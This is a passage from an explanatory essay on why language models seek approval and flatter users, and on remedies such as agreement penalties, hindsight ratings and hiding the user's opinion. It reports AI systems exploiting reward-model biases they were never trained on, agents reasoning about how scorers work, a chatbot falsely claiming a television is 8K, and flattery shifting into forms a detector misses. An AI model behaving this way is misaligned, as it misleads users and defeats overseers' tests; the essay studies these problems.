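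Byrnes considers someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He argues that the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them. An outside rater can reward only what they see, whereas people's internal reward, if Byrnes is right, can respond to what they are thinking and so still works when they are alone.

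Suppose checking the footnote costs the reviewer 1 unit of effort, there is a 2% chance that someone will notice, and their praise would be worth 10. With an outside reward alone, checking is worth

0.02 × 10 − 1 = −0.8

and the reviewer skips it. If imagining a mentor's approval is worth 2 on the spot, checking is worth 1.2. In preference training, a rater who never opens the footnote gives the same rating whether or not the model checked it. Nothing in that rating could reward the model for unseen care.

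Pride also makes people selective about whose approval they want. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. A reviewer who admires academic pharmacologists may not mind a hostile headline that would upset a colleague in the press office. This fits Carpenter's account of an agency that cares about some audiences more than others. A chatbot's training also gives some raters more weight than others, but the developer sets those weights, and they don't depend on the model admiring anyone.

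In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries that even human pride may depend on some small chance of exposure. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI clever enough to know that nobody could catch it might have no such scene to picture. But Byrnes leaves the question open, noting that some people try to be worthy of Jesus or of a cartoon character, even though nobody expects the cartoon character to find out.

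Byrnes's theory is speculative because it relies on groups of neurons that he has inferred but nobody has yet identified. He expects that an AI trained by reinforcement learning alone would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers built one in, and nobody knows how to do that. Language models imitate people who have Approval Reward, so they show some of the same behaviour. He leaves open whether that behaviour would last in more powerful language models.

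### Exploiting a bias that training never rewarded

The most direct experiment on learned goals comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that pursued whatever reward models score highly. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even where it made no sense. They then trained the model to exploit only some of these biases.

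The model also exploited the omitted biases, which it had been told about but never trained to satisfy. To do this, it had to connect what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to do what they reward, so a habit of adding chocolate can't explain the result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them worked out what that objective was.

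So a model can learn to act on its beliefs about what scores well. We can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary preference training has this effect, because the researchers designed every stage to produce it. Developers do not usually give a model a list of its grader's weaknesses and then reward it for using them. Another possible explanation is that the documents gave the model the idea that AI systems exploit such biases, and it was imitating an AI system of that kind.

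Evidence from models that nobody designed for the purpose is more limited. Mallen wrote in January 2026 that some current models already showed signs of seeking reward or something close to it. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents built by OpenAI seemed motivated mainly by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked.

A model that reasons about its grader represents an audience in some way, which the habit explanation did not require. It may still not want the grader's approval for its own sake. A student who asks what the examiner is looking for may want the marks, or a job that requires them, or may be unsure what the question means. Models are often given vague instructions, and working out how someone will judge the result is a sensible way to find out what that person wants.

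Turner's argument suggests why such reasoning could matter later. He doubted that agents would come to pursue reward, mainly because they would seldom be thinking about reward when they earned it. If a model does think about its grader and then gives an answer that scores well, training can strengthen the thinking along with the answer.

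## What reduces approval-seeking?

Developers can try to reduce flattery without knowing whether a model wants approval. They can change the score that training rewards, who gives that score, when the answer is judged, or the wording the model receives. Researchers have tried all four, though mostly on small models or in short experiments.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false claim:

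corrected reward = r − λg

As before, g is 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. They want a policy that agrees no more often than the base policy did but otherwise stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. They prove that exactly one policy does this, and that training reaches it if

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses))

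In the earlier example, raters chose agreement 60% of the time and the base policy agreed 40% of the time. The average weights are 1.5^β and 1, so λ equals the reward gap, ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With the penalty, agreeing and correcting responses score the same, and agreement returns to 40% however strong the optimisation is. The raters' other preferences still affect the scores, because every agreeing response loses the same amount and a clear correction still scores higher than a muddled one.

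This penalty only stops agreement from rising. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models arose before preference training, and the penalty would not remove it. A larger penalty could reduce it. Doubling λ to 0.81 would bias the reward towards correction as much as it had been biased towards agreement, and agreement would fall to 31% at β = 1 and 8% at β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim, because working out a separate one for each prompt would be impractical. The single penalty controls only the average rate of agreement across these prompts. Suppose half of them have a reward gap of 0.81 and the other half have none. At β = 1, a penalty of 0.405 would let agreement rise to 50% on the first half and push it down to 31% on the second.

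Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Training one would require a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a response can endorse a claim by mentioning only the facts in its favour. They also warn that a model may exploit the detector's mistakes during optimisation.

The nearest experiment is Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to score how sycophantic a response is, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. A small open model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When the researchers used the ordinary reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments, the user's opinion affected the comments more as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, it affected them less. They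 did not use the penalty to train a model or check whether the comments got worse in other ways.

Developers can also change the examples a model imitates during fine-tuning. Jerry Wei's team at Google did this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), using invented examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. The method worked best when they left out claims the model could not judge for itself. Papadatos and Freedman report that the method lowered sycophancy by an average of 20% on one set of survey questions but did not lower it on questions about philosophy or politics.

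### Changing who judges

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement partly because they believe the mistake in their own prompt. If so, developers could have someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers. Nobody appears to have tested this by training two models that differ only in who did the rating. More time and a search engine should also help raters who don't know, for example, whether muscle turns into fat, but would do less for raters who know the answer and choose the kinder response anyway.

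Having AI grade responses against written principles avoids asking people to judge replies to their own prompts. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022, which uses a language model's judgements to help train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues trace approval-seeking to human preferences, so they think their results support such methods.

But AI graders have their own biases. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Sonnet was much harsher, and the study estimates that the odds of a response scoring above any given level were about four times as high with Sonnet as with GPT-5. The odds were about five times as high for responses written by GPT-4o as for those written by GPT-5, so the choice of grader mattered almost as much as the choice between those two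 models.

A grader that is merely harsh would do little damage in training, where only the differences between scores matter, but it makes published sycophancy scores hard to compare. A grader that prefers the wrong answers is worse, such as one applying the social-harmony criteria from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study.

### Waiting for the consequences

A rater who judges advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or a course.

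Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing, which Liang and colleagues count as a utility of 0. A dishonest chatbot says that one of the sets is 8K, and the customer buys it. The purchase has a utility of −1, but the customer expects something close to 1 and gives the chatbot a good rating. After the television arrived, the same customer would rate the honest chatbot higher than the dishonest one.

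Real consequences take time to appear, and training on them would mean giving some people bad advice. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what the customer would do and what they would then discover, and showed this to the rater before the rating. The simulation may be wrong about the television, but it does not rely on the chatbot's claims, so overselling does not earn the chatbot a better rating.

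In one study, researchers trained small Llama models as shop assistants, while a larger Llama model played the customers and the raters. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training but their actual utility fell below zero. Satisfaction and utility both rose when the rater saw a simulated outcome before rating. The rater was an AI in both cases, so replacing people with an AI grader doesn't solve the problem if the AI judges at the same moment and with the same information.

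The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. In the table, utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, and the regret rate is based on buyers' decisions to return their purchases.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
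| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer that relied on users' first impressions, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update, would have had no reason to reject the misleading chatbot.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because it includes training and real people. But whether a television has 8K resolution is a known fact, while to judge a business plan, the simulator would have to predict whether the shop would survive. A simulator that was too optimistic about new shops would train the chatbot to be too optimistic as well. The benefit also carried over only weakly to flattery. On a separate test of sycophancy, the model scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

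### Asking instead of telling

Users can reduce sycophancy by asking a question without giving their opinion. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and reworded each as a statement, a belief and a conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when asked a question. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when the user made an assertion, and were highest when the user sounded most certain.

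The researchers then tried three remedies on the assertions. The reductions here are calculated from their statistical estimates.

| Remedy | Reduction in the odds of scoring above any given level of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer without being sycophantic | 46% |
| Have the model turn the assertion into a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Have another model write the question and pass on only that | 81% |

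The last remedy may work best because the answering model never learns what the user believes, just as an examiner who can't see the names on the papers can't favour anyone. However, the study's questions had no right answers, so it couldn't measure whether the responses became more accurate. The scores were also low to begin with, and the median across all conditions was 1 out of 15.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is less reliable than the first row suggests. *SWAY* (2026) found that this instruction had no effect on some models and made others more sycophantic. Prompting the models to reason about counterfactuals (what would follow if things were otherwise) reduced sycophancy to near zero in most of them.

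### What the companies changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI said it would refine its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users seemed to like the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, which is something like an agreement penalty.

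In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%, as graded by AI models. The figure covers only responses to distress, so it doesn't measure whether the model still overpraises business plans.

Outside tests also suggest progress. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-5 was far less sycophantic than GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 was also one of the two graders, and the analysis did not account for any bias toward its own answers.

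In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat, and allowed only yes or no answers to avoid needing AI graders. Parikh compared "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?", which shows the answer the user wants. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Haiku said yes 7 points more often to the second version, while the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 said yes 39 points less often. OpenAI's models went from 4 points more often to 28 points less often.

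These figures can't show why the models changed, since newer models are also more capable. Parikh found no such resistance at any stage of training in four families of open models. That would make sense if the large companies had added a training step that the open recipes lack, but it doesn't identify the step.

### Safeguards for officials and models

Governments have similar ways to limit an agency's concern for its image. On the FDA's advisory committees, for example, an outside specialist can call the evidence weak without worrying about promotion at the agency. OpenAI's mental health experts had a comparable role. Auditors can also check the results of an agency's decisions, as evaluators do for a chatbot's advice when they give hindsight feedback.

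Some of these safeguards affect how officials work before anyone finds a fault. A drug reviewer may check a file more carefully just because a committee will discuss it in public next month. Suppose skipping a check saves an official 1 unit of effort, but there is a 10% chance of an audit that would cause embarrassment as bad as 20 units of extra effort. The expected loss is 2 units and the gain is 1, so the official does the work properly even if the audit never happens.

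Announcing an audit does not change a model that flatters out of habit. If the developer inspects 10% of the model's responses and deducts 20 points from each bad one it finds, the average penalty for a bad response is again 2 points, and training will gradually change the habit. If the auditors only write a report, the model doesn't change. The report may still embarrass the company into retraining it, and OpenAI's promise to block bad launches likewise relies on the foresight of its staff. A model that did aim for a high score might respond as soon as the audit was announced, but perhaps only in conversations it expected someone to audit.

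Insulating an agency or a model from its audience can reduce approval-seeking even if it has no foresight or shame. Some regulators' leaders serve fixed terms, so a minister cannot easily dismiss them over an unpopular decision. A developer can do something similar by leaving thumbs-up clicks out of the reward, or by hiding the user's opinion from the model. This works whatever the model's motives, because the audience's approval no longer affects the score. But the developer also loses information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out. Similarly, a drug regulator that never heard from patients might not notice the harm that delays cause.

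### What the remedies cost

Researchers have measured one drawback of reducing approval-seeking, which is needless contradiction. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes 59% of the time. When the user wrote "I should go with Luna, right?", it said yes only 8% of the time, although nothing was wrong with the name. Some of the other replies may have been refusals to choose, which a yes-or-no test can't separate from disagreement. The counterfactual prompt in *SWAY* also made a Claude Haiku model that already leaned slightly against the user lean further, moving its score from −0.081 to −0.374, where zero would mean no lean. A remedy that suits most models can therefore make one that already leans against the user contradict them more.

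The claim that reducing sycophancy makes chatbots less warm is partly conjecture. Surge AI, which runs human evaluations of chatbots, describes complaints that GPT-5 felt stiff and robotic after GPT-4o, but these don't show that training against sycophancy was the cause. Dubois and colleagues warn that strong measures could make a chatbot seem less caring when someone needs support, though they did not measure this. Any loss of warmth may be avoidable, since affirmation swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments whether or not the tone was warm. A chatbot could probably be kind while telling someone they owe a friend an apology.

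A third danger is that training reduces only the flattery that the detector catches. Suppose the base policy agrees openly with a false claim in 30% of responses, hints at agreement in 10% and corrects the user in 60%. Both kinds of agreement score the usual 0.405 points higher than correction, but the detector catches and penalises only the open kind. At β = 5, open agreement falls to 18% and hinted agreement rises to 46%. A developer relying on the detector would see an improvement, even though total agreement has risen from 40% to 64%.

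Those numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this has happened in a commercial model. But Parikh's results are what we might expect if it had. The models that resisted "right?" agreed more often when the question was phrased in other ways. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Claude Fable 5 said yes 32 points less often than usual to "right?" but 14 points more often to "maybe?".

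Agreeing with someone who has already chosen a cat's name may just be good manners, and Parikh did not test false claims. The test also can't distinguish between a model that has learned to resist a phrase and one making a judgement that happens to accompany it. Even so, a model trained against one phrasing could pass any test that keeps using it, so Parikh recommends changing the test's wording with each release.
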